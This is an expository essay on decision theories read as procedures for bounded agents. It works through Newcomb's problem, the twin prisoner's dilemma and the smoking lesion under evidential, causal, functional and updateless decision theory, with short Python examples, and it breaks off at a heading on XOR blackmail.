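# Decision theories as procedures for bounded agents, and how much of their reasoning a predictor can see

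## Newcomb's problem and three ways to value an action

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when it does not know for certain what each will lead to. Most of the field starts from the rule that the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome (the outcome's utility), multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and adds up the products. Decision theorists disagree about what "if the agent takes the action" means, and evidential, causal and functional decision theory are three interpretations. They give the same answer in most everyday choices, but they can give different answers when somebody has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction beforehand. The standard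 example is Newcomb's problem.

A decision theory can be read as a philosophical thesis about which choice is rational, or as a procedure that a person or a program could carry out step by step. If we read it as a procedure, we can ask how long the steps take and whether somebody else could carry them out too.

### The standard problem

An agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor that is usually right examined the agent and forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing can change the contents now. The agent knows all of this but does not know what the forecast was.

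| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, an American physicist, stated the problem in 1960. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that he never published it, though he discussed it at length with philosophers and physicists. Benford, who worked with him, recalls that Newcomb would take only the opaque box. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who brought the problem into print in 1969, favoured taking both. Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's count of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle. Among these readers, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and five proposed some form of cheating. Another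 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that such a predictor cannot exist.

Small changes to the conditions of the problem can change the answer. The statistician Neal (2026) gives the fullest list of these conditions in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. It plays once, cares only about the money, and values each extra dollar equally. The predictor is correct with probability R, whether a person takes one box or two. Finally, nothing the agent knows about itself gives it reason to expect an accuracy other than R for either choice. This last condition is easy to break. An agent that knows which of its traits the predictor looked at, and how people with that trait usually choose, can work out what is in the opaque box before choosing.

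Opinions differ on how large R must be. Newcomb did not insist on a perfect predictor. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks many people would still take only one, and notes that several philosophers use 0.9.

### Conditional expectation and the 0.5005 threshold

Evidential decision theory (EDT) fills in the "if" with conditional probability. The probability of a state S given an action A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability that A holds:

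P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A)

Suppose 200 people have faced the boxes and 100 of them took only the opaque one. If 90 of those 100 found the million, the probability of a full box given one-boxing is 90/100, or 0.9. Conditioning on one-boxing means looking only at the one-boxers.

The value of an action a under EDT is the expected utility U computed with these conditional probabilities:

EDT: choose the a with the highest E[U | A = a]

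MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, condense the rule into a slogan: choose the action with the best news value. Learning that one has taken only the opaque box would be excellent news, because the predictor has then most likely filled it. With R = 0.9 the sums are:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

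An agent that follows EDT therefore one-boxes, and it would do so even with a far worse predictor. For any R, one-boxing is worth R × 1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more when R × 2,000,000 > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. At exactly 0.5005, each choice is worth $500,500.

The threshold is so close to 0.5 because the possible prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the sure one. If the ratio were ten to one, the predictor would need an accuracy above 0.55. Many of Gardner's correspondents found the same threshold and saw no further problem. The threshold depends on treating the millionth dollar as worth as much as the first, as Nozick pointed out in his comments on their letters.

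The formula is undefined when P(A) = 0, because it divides by P(A). An agent certain that it will take both boxes has no probabilities conditional on one-boxing, so it cannot compute the value of one-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats this as a weakness of EDT, because an EDT agent with sufficiently extreme prior beliefs about its own behaviour will two-box after all. The figures above assume that the agent gives both choices nonzero probability.

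### Dominance and intervention

The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Taking both yields $1,000 more in either case, so decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

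Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He mistakenly treats the result as settled, when studying makes passing more likely. One repair is to allow dominance reasoning only when the probabilities of the states are the same whichever action the agent takes. That would rule it out in Newcomb's problem, where a full box is much more probable given one-boxing.

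Nozick set out this repair in his original essay and then rejected it because of cases like this one, which Gardner reprinted. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of an inherited disease that strikes in one's thirties, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The man is choosing between academic life, which he mildly prefers, and professional baseball. Becoming an academic would be evidence that he carries the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball to avoid an early death, because his choice of career has no effect on who his father was. On this view, dominance fails only when the action influences the state, not when it is merely evidence about the state. Nozick conceded that a clear case does not settle an unclear one, and that whoever offers the parallel must also explain why Newcomb's problem seems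 harder.

Causal decision theory (CDT) builds the distinction into its formula, and two ideas from statistics make the distinction exact. The first is the causal graph, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the graph that MacDermott and colleagues draw for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to both the choice and the prediction, and from each of those to the payoff. No arrow runs between the choice and the prediction, which agree so often because the predisposition causes both.

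The other idea is intervention. In the models used by Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, an equation fixes each variable from its causes. To intervene on a variable is to delete its equation and put a chosen value in its place wherever the variable appears in the others. Whatever lies downstream of it may change, and everything upstream stays as it was. Setting the choice to "one box" in this way cuts the arrow from predisposition to choice, so the new value carries no information about the predisposition, or about the prediction. Writing "do" for an intervention, the rule is:

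CDT: choose the a with the highest E[U | do(A = a)]

Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Intervening on the choice leaves p alone, which gives:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The difference is $1,000 for every value of p and does not depend on R, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes whether R is 0.51 or 0.99. Several older versions of CDT give the same result here. Some use probabilities of statements like "if I did this, that would happen", and others average over hypotheses about what depends on the agent's act.

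If the agent foresees that it will take both boxes, and R = 0.9, it sets p at 0.1. It then values two-boxing at $101,000 and one-boxing at $100,000, so it takes both boxes, even though it expects to leave with far less than the people who took one. Defenders of one-boxing consider this a strong objection, since one-boxers average $900,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial reconciliation, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, but irrational to one-box once the boxes are in place.

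Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor sets the probability of each prediction given each choice, and the player sets only how likely each choice is. In the two-boxer's game, the player's choice is statistically independent of the prediction. Each answer is right for its own game, and no one can play both at once. Neal objects that the second game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is central to the problem. A prediction can be correlated with a choice without causally depending on it, so CDT does not need the independence that Wolpert and Benford build into the two-boxer's game. The objection seems right, because choice and prediction in the causal graph above remain correlated until an intervention cuts the link.

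### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third way to fill in the "if". Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048, will both show 7336. Neither affects the other, but they agree because both compute the same sum. When two processes compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say their results "subjunctively depend" on that function. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has an accurate model of how the agent decides, then the prediction and the choice are related in the same way as the two displays.

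Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule that follows from taking this relation seriously. The agent treats its choice as the output of its decision procedure, and picks the output that would be best given everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions. In the formula, P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, and x for its observations:

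FDT: choose the a with the highest E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

CDT intervenes on the physical act, whereas FDT intervenes on the result of the computation that produces the act. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, that result replaces the predisposition and has arrows to both the choice and the prediction, so setting it to "one box" makes a full box likely. At R = 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. EDT gives the same values here, but the two theories can disagree in other problems, such as the version in which both boxes are transparent.

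Unlike the other two rules, this one requires a graph that covers dependence on mathematical facts as well as on physical causes, and a way to make sense of suppositions that contradict mathematics. If a function returns "one box", its returning "two boxes" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different total. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for constructing such a graph and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They also hold that statistical correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. Two calculators may both be pink, for example, without the colour of one depending on the colour of the other. The arrow from the agent's function to the prediction therefore needs a justification, which only facts about how the predictor works can provide.

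### Bounded agents and the predictor's access

All three formulas describe an agent that can evaluate every action against a complete model of its situation, which no real agent can do. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that solving their equations with a realistic model would be intractable. They study the ideal case because they conjecture that limited versions of the three agents would show similar strengths and weaknesses.

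The economist Herbert Simon studied such limits directly. In a 1955 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes, he asked for a theory of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. Simon (2008) again names limits of both knowledge and computational capacity in *Rationality, bounded*. A bounded agent is one that has limited time, memory and knowledge, and cannot work out every consequence of what it knows. For example, someone who knows the rules of addition has everything needed to find 6288 + 1048, but does not know the total before doing the sum.

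An agent's choice can be like that total. A choice is the output of a computation if some process takes in the agent's beliefs, aims and observations and returns an action. If the process involves no chance, the same inputs always yield the same action. What the agent will do is then settled before it finishes deliberating, though it may have no way to find out except by deliberating. Another party might find the answer sooner by a different method. MacDermott and colleagues remark that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but that other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code.

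The usual statement of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's record and leaves its method open. Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, considers the standard arguments on both sides incomplete for this reason. He argues that a more complete one must consider how the predictor makes its prediction, and that it supports a form of CDT. The relevant facts are what the predictor can observe of the process that produces the choice, and how much computation it can spend on it. Together these make up the predictor's access, which can take several forms:

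- The predictor may have only statistics, and forecast whatever people with similar traits or histories have usually chosen.
- It may run a copy of the agent, in which case, as the computer scientist Aaronson points out, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy.
- It may know how likely the agent is to make each choice without being able to foresee the coin toss, or the turn in the agent's deliberation, that decides the matter.
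- It may have the text of the agent's program and try to prove what the program will do.
- It may have less computing time than the agent, and have to commit itself to a forecast before it could finish running the agent's procedure.
- It may meet the same agent many times, so that each has a record of what the other did before.

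## Decision theories written as programs

A person or a computer could carry out each of the three formulas step by step, at least in a problem as small as Newcomb's. Yudkowsky and Soares outline the procedure that all three share. The agent keeps a model of the world. For each available action, it makes an altered copy of the model, which they call a hypothetical, to represent what would happen if it took that action. It calculates the expected utility in each hypothetical and takes the action that scores highest. The agent does not have to believe a hypothetical and can discard it after the comparison.

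The theories differ in what the model must contain and in how the agent alters it.

| Procedure | Inputs | What the agent does for each action a |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Probabilities and observations | Conditions the probabilities on the observations and on taking a |
| CDT | Probabilities, observations and a causal graph | Conditions on the observations, sets its act to a, and recomputes whatever lies downstream of the act |
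| FDT | Probabilities, observations and a graph that also covers dependence on mathematical facts | Sets the output of its own decision function, for the observations it has made, to a, and recomputes whatever lies downstream of that output |

### An agent that refers to its own output

FDT takes the most explaining, because the agent has to represent the very program it is running. In Newcomb's problem, with the 99 per cent accurate predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the steps are these:

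1. The agent puts a variable into its graph for the output of its own decision function. It needs only a name for this output and does not have to know the value. A program can contain an accurate description of itself, as the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, so the self-reference does no harm.
2. It draws arrows from that variable to everything that depends on the output. Here, these are its own act and the prediction, and a further arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box.
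3. It sets the variable to "one box" and recomputes everything downstream. The opaque box is now full with probability 0.99, and the expected value is $990,000.
4. It goes back to the original model and sets the variable to "two boxes". The opaque box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.
5. It compares the two values and returns "one box".

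An agent that understands this procedure can be almost certain that it will one-box, and therefore 99 per cent sure that the box is full. It still doesn't take both boxes, because to evaluate two-boxing it has to suppose that its function returns "two boxes", and under that supposition the box is probably empty. The comparison uses only such hypotheticals, not the agent's confidence that the box is actually full.

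EDT and CDT condition on what the agent has seen, whereas an FDT agent that sees something new switches to the variable for its function's output on the new input. This difference has no effect in the standard Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, but it matters when the agent can see the result of the prediction.

### Timeless decision theory and the twin prisoner's dilemma

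Yudkowsky had developed a forerunner of FDT some years earlier, called timeless decision theory (TDT). In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he summarizes it in one sentence, which is that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever else that computation runs. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) develops the idea as an extension of causal graphs.

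An example that Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, adapts from Yudkowsky shows the reason for the extension. Mayan engineers build a calculator from cords and pegs, while cartographers in Song Dynasty China build one from an abacus. The two groups have never had contact. Both machines are set to multiply 758439 by 990452, and nobody yet knows whether the third digit of the answer is odd or even. Someone then sees that the third digit on the Chinese machine is odd. A causal graph with no link between the machines still implies a 50 per cent chance that the Mayan machine will show an even digit, which is wrong if both machines work.

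Adding shared physical causes to the graph does not help. Once we know that both machines multiply correctly, we learn nothing more about what they will display from their histories, so the two displays are again independent in the graph. We can fix this by adding a node for the product itself, which Altair calls a logical node, with an arrow to each display. Reading one display then gives us information about the product, and therefore about the other display.

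A TDT agent does the same with choices. It looks for parts of its model that result from the same calculation and gives them a common logical node. One of these nodes stands for the output of its own decision process, and the agent intervenes on that node but otherwise proceeds as a CDT agent would. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* adds that the agent draws no conclusions about the causes of the computation beyond its starting state, and that it recomputes the consequences of each output, even those it already knows.

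The difference from CDT shows in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two agents run the same program in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs to one of them:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 10 | −20 |
| Agent defects | 20 | −5 |

The agent's act has no effect on the twin, so a CDT agent compares the rows within each column. Defecting is better by 10 if the twin cooperates and by 15 if the twin defects. The agent therefore defects, its twin does the same for the same reason, and each gets −5. An EDT agent cooperates because its cooperation is excellent evidence that the twin cooperates too. TDT and FDT agents also cooperate. They treat both choices as determined by one logical node, so they compare 10 for mutual cooperation with −5 for mutual defection. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher David Lewis, who showed in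 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice corresponding to the prediction.

An agent is rarely certain that it faces a twin, so Altair's graph for the general case has one node for TDT's output and another for any different algorithm the opponent may be using. Let q be the probability that the opponent is a twin, and suppose that any other opponent always defects. Cooperating is then worth 10q − 20(1 − q) and defecting is worth −5, so the agent should cooperate if q is above 0.5. If other opponents always cooperate, the agent gains 10 by defecting against them rather than cooperating, instead of 15, and the threshold falls to 0.4. If the opponent certainly uses an unrelated algorithm, q is zero and TDT agrees with CDT.

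This approach depends on the agent recognising which calculations are the same as its own. Altair concedes that nobody has an algorithm for placing logical nodes or assigning them probabilities.

### Choosing a whole policy

TDT selects an action for the situation the agent is in. In an August 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai proposed another approach, later called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program S that receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S, or a logically equivalent subroutine, with that input will also receive Y.

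Dai extends this to the physical world by treating the world as a program that calls S in one or more places. The agent looks for those places, works out how the world would run for each possible output, and returns the output that leads to the run it prefers. If it is unsure which program describes the world, it considers a list of candidates.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this out formally. The agent has a utility function U over the ways the world programs might run, which he calls execution histories. It also has a function M, the "mathematical intuition", which gives the probability of a history E if the agent returns Y on input X. The value of an output is a sum over histories:

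UDT1: on input X, return the Y with the highest Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

The theory is called updateless because the agent never conditions on its observations. Dai uses an urn of five red balls and five white ones to show that the agent can still learn. Before each ball is drawn, the agent states the probability that it will be red, and earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Its input is the list of balls drawn so far. The output that maximises the average score over all possible orders is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, so the agent starts at 0.5 and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red. Ordinary conditioning would give the same answers, but the agent finds them by choosing the output for each input that scores best overall.

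UDT1 still chooses one output at a time, so copies of an agent can fail to coordinate. Suppose two copies wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2, each can see its own room number, and both win a prize if one presses button A and the other presses button B. The copy in room 1 has to guess what the program returns on the input "room 2", and the copy in room 2 has to guess what it returns on "room 1". The best button for each copy is the one the other doesn't press, so if they choose separately, both may press the same button.

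Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, avoids this by choosing a policy, that is, a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs:

UDT1.1: find the f with the highest Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f(X)

The search for f does not use X, so both copies carry out the same search. If the search returns "A in room 1, B in room 2", both win. Two policies are equally good here, so the program needs a fixed way to break ties, such as taking the first one in the list. Once the agent has found f, it can remember it and do no further calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that compares policies, though their 2017 paper uses single actions for simplicity.

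### Searching for the best policy

The picture of the world as a program that calls the agent leads to a shorter definition. Let Env be a program that takes a policy as its input, runs the whole decision problem with that policy, and returns the utility. The rule is then:

Program search: choose the policy with the highest Env(policy)

This formula has no conditional probabilities and no interventions. All the information about who depends on whom is in the text of Env. For the twin prisoner's dilemma, the text can be as short as this:

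```
def twin_dilemma(policy):
    mine = policy()
    twins = policy()
    return payoff[mine, twins]
```

The line that sets `mine` runs the policy to get the agent's choice. The next line runs the same policy again to get the twin's choice, because the twin has the same program. The last line looks up the agent's payoff in the table above. Suppose the only policies on the list are "always cooperate" and "always defect". Under either policy, both calls return the same choice, so the payoffs 20 and −20 never come up. The program returns 10 for "always cooperate" and −5 for "always defect", so the search selects cooperation.

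Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor takes a few more lines:

```
def newcomb(policy):
    forecast = policy()
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
    choice = policy()
    if choice == "one box":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The predictor runs the policy to forecast the agent's choice and fills the opaque box based on that forecast. Later the agent runs the same policy to choose, and the program returns the money. The one-boxing policy earns $1,000,000 and the two-boxing policy earns $1,000. To model a predictor with accuracy R = 0.9, we could add a line that reverses the forecast one time in ten. The average payoffs would then be $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the same values that EDT and FDT give.

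CDT corresponds to changing the value of `choice` while the program is running. We give the program a second input, `override`, and insert one line immediately after the line that sets `choice`:

```
    choice = override
```

The forecast still depends on `policy`, but the amount the agent receives now also depends on `override`. A CDT agent holds the policy fixed and compares the two values of the override. Overriding with "two boxes" earns $1,000 more whatever the policy is, as in the dominance argument. The override lets the program return any of the four amounts in Newcomb's payoff table, whereas without it the program can return only two of them if the predictor is perfect.

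### Whether the dispute is about the environment

The theories seem to share a single rule, which is to pick whatever brings the highest return, and to disagree only about which program describes the environment. If an agent could overwrite its choice in a way that the predictor had not foreseen, two-boxing would be best. A cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a one-boxing machine at the right moment would have that effect. If the agent can change only its policy, and the predictor runs that policy, one-boxing is best.

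A causal decision theorist can reject this account of the disagreement. She can accept the original `newcomb` program, predict that the forecast will be "two boxes", and expect to leave with $1,000. She uses the override line only to work out what her act causes, and does not believe that it is part of the world. A doctor uses the same method when asking what a drug would do if patients took it at random, without believing that they do.

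She would object to the search. By the time she chooses, the line that sets `forecast` has already run, and `opaque` has a value. The search restarts the program from the top for each policy and lets the forecast change, so it finds the policy that would have been best to have at the start. She agrees that this policy is one-boxing, but she wants to know what to do now, with the opaque box already filled or left empty. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the same argument even when both boxes are transparent. It holds that taking both is rational because doing so guarantees $1,000 more, although almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million.

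Yudkowsky and Soares answer that her method requires her to imagine something impossible, that a predictor known to be perfect makes a mistake on exactly this decision. The Alignment Forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* similarly objects that a CDT agent models its own decision as "magic", with no causes feeding into it. The causal decision theorist can reply that FDT also requires an impossible supposition, that a function returns something other than what it does return. This difficulty is most severe for programs that choose by searching for proofs.

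Program search actually runs each policy, but it still relies on supposing that a program does something other than what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares found the same problem in a similar proposal, in which the agent goes through a list of functions, asks how well it would do with each, and imitates the best. The agent's real function is the one that carries out this search, and it is not on the list. The predictor studies the searching function, so to score a listed function, the agent has to suppose that everyone who predicts the searching function would predict as if it behaved like the listed one. In the `newcomb` code, whoever wrote the environment made that supposition by using the same `policy()` for the forecast and the choice.

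The code shows that the two sides differ over whether to rerun the forecast for each option or hold it fixed. They can disagree about this while agreeing on every line of the environment, so the dispute is not simply about the environment. The environment still matters because it specifies how the predictor makes its forecast. The line `forecast = policy()` describes a predictor that can run the agent's policy. If the predictor had only statistics about people of the agent's age and profession, that line would be false, and changing the policy might not change the forecast.

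### Classifying the theories with mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues sort the theories using mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a node for the agent's choice, and a mechanised one adds a node for the decision rule that produces the choice. In a problem with one decision, the decision rule is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the decision rule to the choice, and another runs to the mechanism that produces the prediction, because the predictor bases its forecast on how the agent decides. The decision rule replaces the vaguer "predisposition" in the earlier graph.

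They classify a theory by two features. The first is how the agent calculates expected utility: by conditioning, by intervening in a graph of physical causes, or by intervening in a graph that also includes logical dependence. The second is whether the agent evaluates actions given what it has observed (updateful) or evaluates decision rules while ignoring the observation (updateless). Together, these give six theories. The table shows what each does in Newcomb's problem, a version of it with transparent boxes, and the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the transparent version, the predictor fills the second box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box if it saw that box full.

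| Theory | What the agent does in its model | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the action and the observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the action in a physical graph, conditions on the observation | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervenes on the action in a logical graph, conditions on the observation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
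| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the decision rule in a physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervenes on the decision rule in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT, which some philosophers call policy-CDT, one-boxes without relying on any dependence beyond physical causation. The agent's decision rule physically causes the prediction, so an agent that intervenes on the rule will one-box. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, however, neither twin's rule physically causes the other's. MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways to understand an intervention there. A physical intervention changes what the shared source code compiles to only on the agent's own machine, while a logical intervention changes what it compiles to everywhere, and so changes both twins. Updateless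 CDT uses the physical intervention and defects, whereas FDT uses the logical one and cooperates.

The `twin_dilemma` program builds in the logical intervention by passing one policy to both players. A physical version would take the twin's policy as a separate, fixed input. The search would then select "defect" whatever that input was.

The classification also shows what each kind of agent has to find out before it can choose. An EDT agent can record what similar agents did in the same problem and what they got. A CDT agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns actions that the predictor could not have foreseen. An FDT agent needs to know what would change if its function had a different output, and nobody can describe an experiment that would measure this. MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem for FDT. They think updateless EDT could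 probably replace FDT, since it needs only observed correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. Needing only correlations is a considerable practical advantage, provided the agent has seen enough cases in which agents with different decision rules faced the same kind of predictor.

### Criteria of rational choice and decision procedures

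A criterion of rational choice states what makes a choice rational, while a decision procedure is a series of steps an agent follows to choose. CDT's criterion is that a choice is rational if no available alternative has causal effects with higher expected utility. CDT's procedure is to calculate those expected utilities and take the action with the highest. Following the procedure can itself fail to meet the criterion. For example, someone who wants to fall asleep does best to stop thinking about what would help them do so.

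Newcomb's problem gives a CDT agent a reason of this kind. Suppose the agent learns today that the predictor will examine it tomorrow, and it can replace its program tonight. Installing a one-boxing program would cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing and fill the box. At R = 0.9, installing that program is worth $900,000, and keeping the CDT program is worth $101,000. By CDT's criterion, the agent should therefore install the one-boxing program, even though one-boxing will be the wrong choice by the same criterion when the agent later chooses. Yudkowsky compares a firm resolution made in advance to pressing a button that locks in the choice before the predictor moves.

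If the predictor examined the agent yesterday, installing a new program tonight cannot change what is in the box, so a CDT agent has no reason to install one that one-boxes. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will therefore stop using CDT for future problems but keep it for those already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious fault because they reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses. They acknowledge that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency as rational.

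How serious the fault is depends on whether the theory is meant as a criterion or a procedure. A criterion can be correct even if its followers would do better not to calculate with it, as the example of falling asleep suggests. But if an agent using a procedure would decide to pay to replace it, that procedure is a poor choice of program wherever predictors are common. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the newer theories' recommendations but explains them as cooperation with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory proper. On that account, the causal decision theorist could keep her criterion and still leave the $1,000 behind.

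### The best program for a given machine

If the question is which program to install, the time it takes to run matters as well. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this into a standard called bounded optimality. Take a particular machine, a class of environments and a utility function. The bounded-optimal program is the one that, out of all the programs the machine can run, achieves the highest expected utility when the machine runs it in those environments:

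Bounded optimality: choose the program in L(M) with the highest V(program, M, E, U)

Here M is the machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, E the class of environments, and U the utility function. V is the expected utility of actually running the program in an environment that keeps changing while the machine computes.

Suppose a machine has one second to choose among a thousand actions, and gets nothing if it answers late. A program that evaluates all thousand would find the best action, worth 100, but needs ten seconds. Another program evaluates the fifty most promising actions in half a second and usually finds one worth about 95. The faster program is better for this machine, although the slower one would give better answers on a machine fast enough to finish in time. A boundedly optimal program may sometimes miss the best action, and may even choose badly in rare situations if the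 time it saves improves its results in common ones.

The standard applies to programs, and a designer can use it to compare them without making the machine do the comparison. It needs no special clause for predictors, because if the environments include one that inspects the program and fills boxes accordingly, V already includes the effect of that inspection. For a machine that will meet only such predictors, a one-line program that returns "one box" is as good as any. That program would be useless for almost anything else, so the best program depends on which environments are in the class and how common each is.

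In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) look instead for an ideal procedure that artificial systems could approximate. They argue that neither CDT nor EDT can serve as that ideal, and turn to policy selection and reasoning about logical counterfactuals. Such an ideal would give designers something to aim at, but the closest approximation a machine can run might not be its best program, because a cruder method may leave more time for acting.

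### What program search leaves unsolved

Program search assumes that the agent already has the environment program, which the story supplied in the examples. A real agent has only its observations, and many programs fit the same observations. An agent that sees a thousand one-boxers find a million dollars can't tell from this whether the predictor runs their policies or has noticed some trait that one-boxers share. If the agent is thinking of changing its policy, the best choice may depend on which is true. Dai names two open problems. One is how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims the agent has not yet worked out, such as what a long program will return. The other is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

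The search is usually impossible to complete. Newcomb's problem has only two policies, but an agent that receives twenty yes-or-no observations has 1,048,576 possible inputs. With two actions, it has 2^1,048,576 policies, and infinitely many programs implement them. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. An agent that runs candidates one after another therefore needs a time limit, and a longer limit may change which policy it selects.

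Another difficulty arises when two programs try to simulate each other. If the predictor starts by running the agent's program, and the agent starts by running the predictor's program to find out what is in the box, each simulation starts another and neither program ever returns an answer. One remedy is for each program to have a small chance, at every level, of answering immediately without simulating the other. The chain of simulations then ends eventually, but there is a very small chance that it runs far longer than the predictor or the agent has time for.

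## Cases in which the procedures give different answers

In Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, EDT and FDT agree and CDT differs. In two of the five other cases, only EDT differs, and in the remaining three, only FDT does. Dollars represent utility in all five.

### The smoking lesion

In a problem devised by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, an agent is deciding whether to smoke. In this imaginary world, a lesion causes people to love smoking, and 99 per cent of the time it also gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

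Yudkowsky and Soares get EDT's answer to the smoking lesion problem by relabelling their model of Newcomb's problem. Smoking replaces two-boxing, the lesion replaces the predisposition to two-box, and death replaces the empty box. If all smokers have the lesion and nobody else does, the expected values are $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, the same as in Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor.

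An EDT agent therefore refrains from smoking. A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which does not change the chance of a lesion, so it values smoking $1,000 more than refraining and smokes. An FDT agent also smokes. Its graph has an arrow from its decision function to the act but none to the cancer, because a lesion does not model the agent or predict what it will do.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot both one-box and smoke. In each problem, something beyond the agent's influence has already determined whether it gets the million, and the agent then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky answers that the two problems differ in a way that matters even by CDT's standards. In his test, a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments, one to one-box, which takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast, and one to refrain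 from smoking, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent will accept the first because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but turn down the second because giving up smoking doesn't affect the lesion.

The smoking lesion problem is a weaker objection to EDT than it looks. An agent that notices its craving for cigarettes already has the evidence about the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it. Under this argument, the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", an EDT agent smokes (though it also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem). To block the defence, the agent must be ignorant of its own desires, which Yudkowsky and Soares concede is contrived. They add that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

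### XOR blackmail

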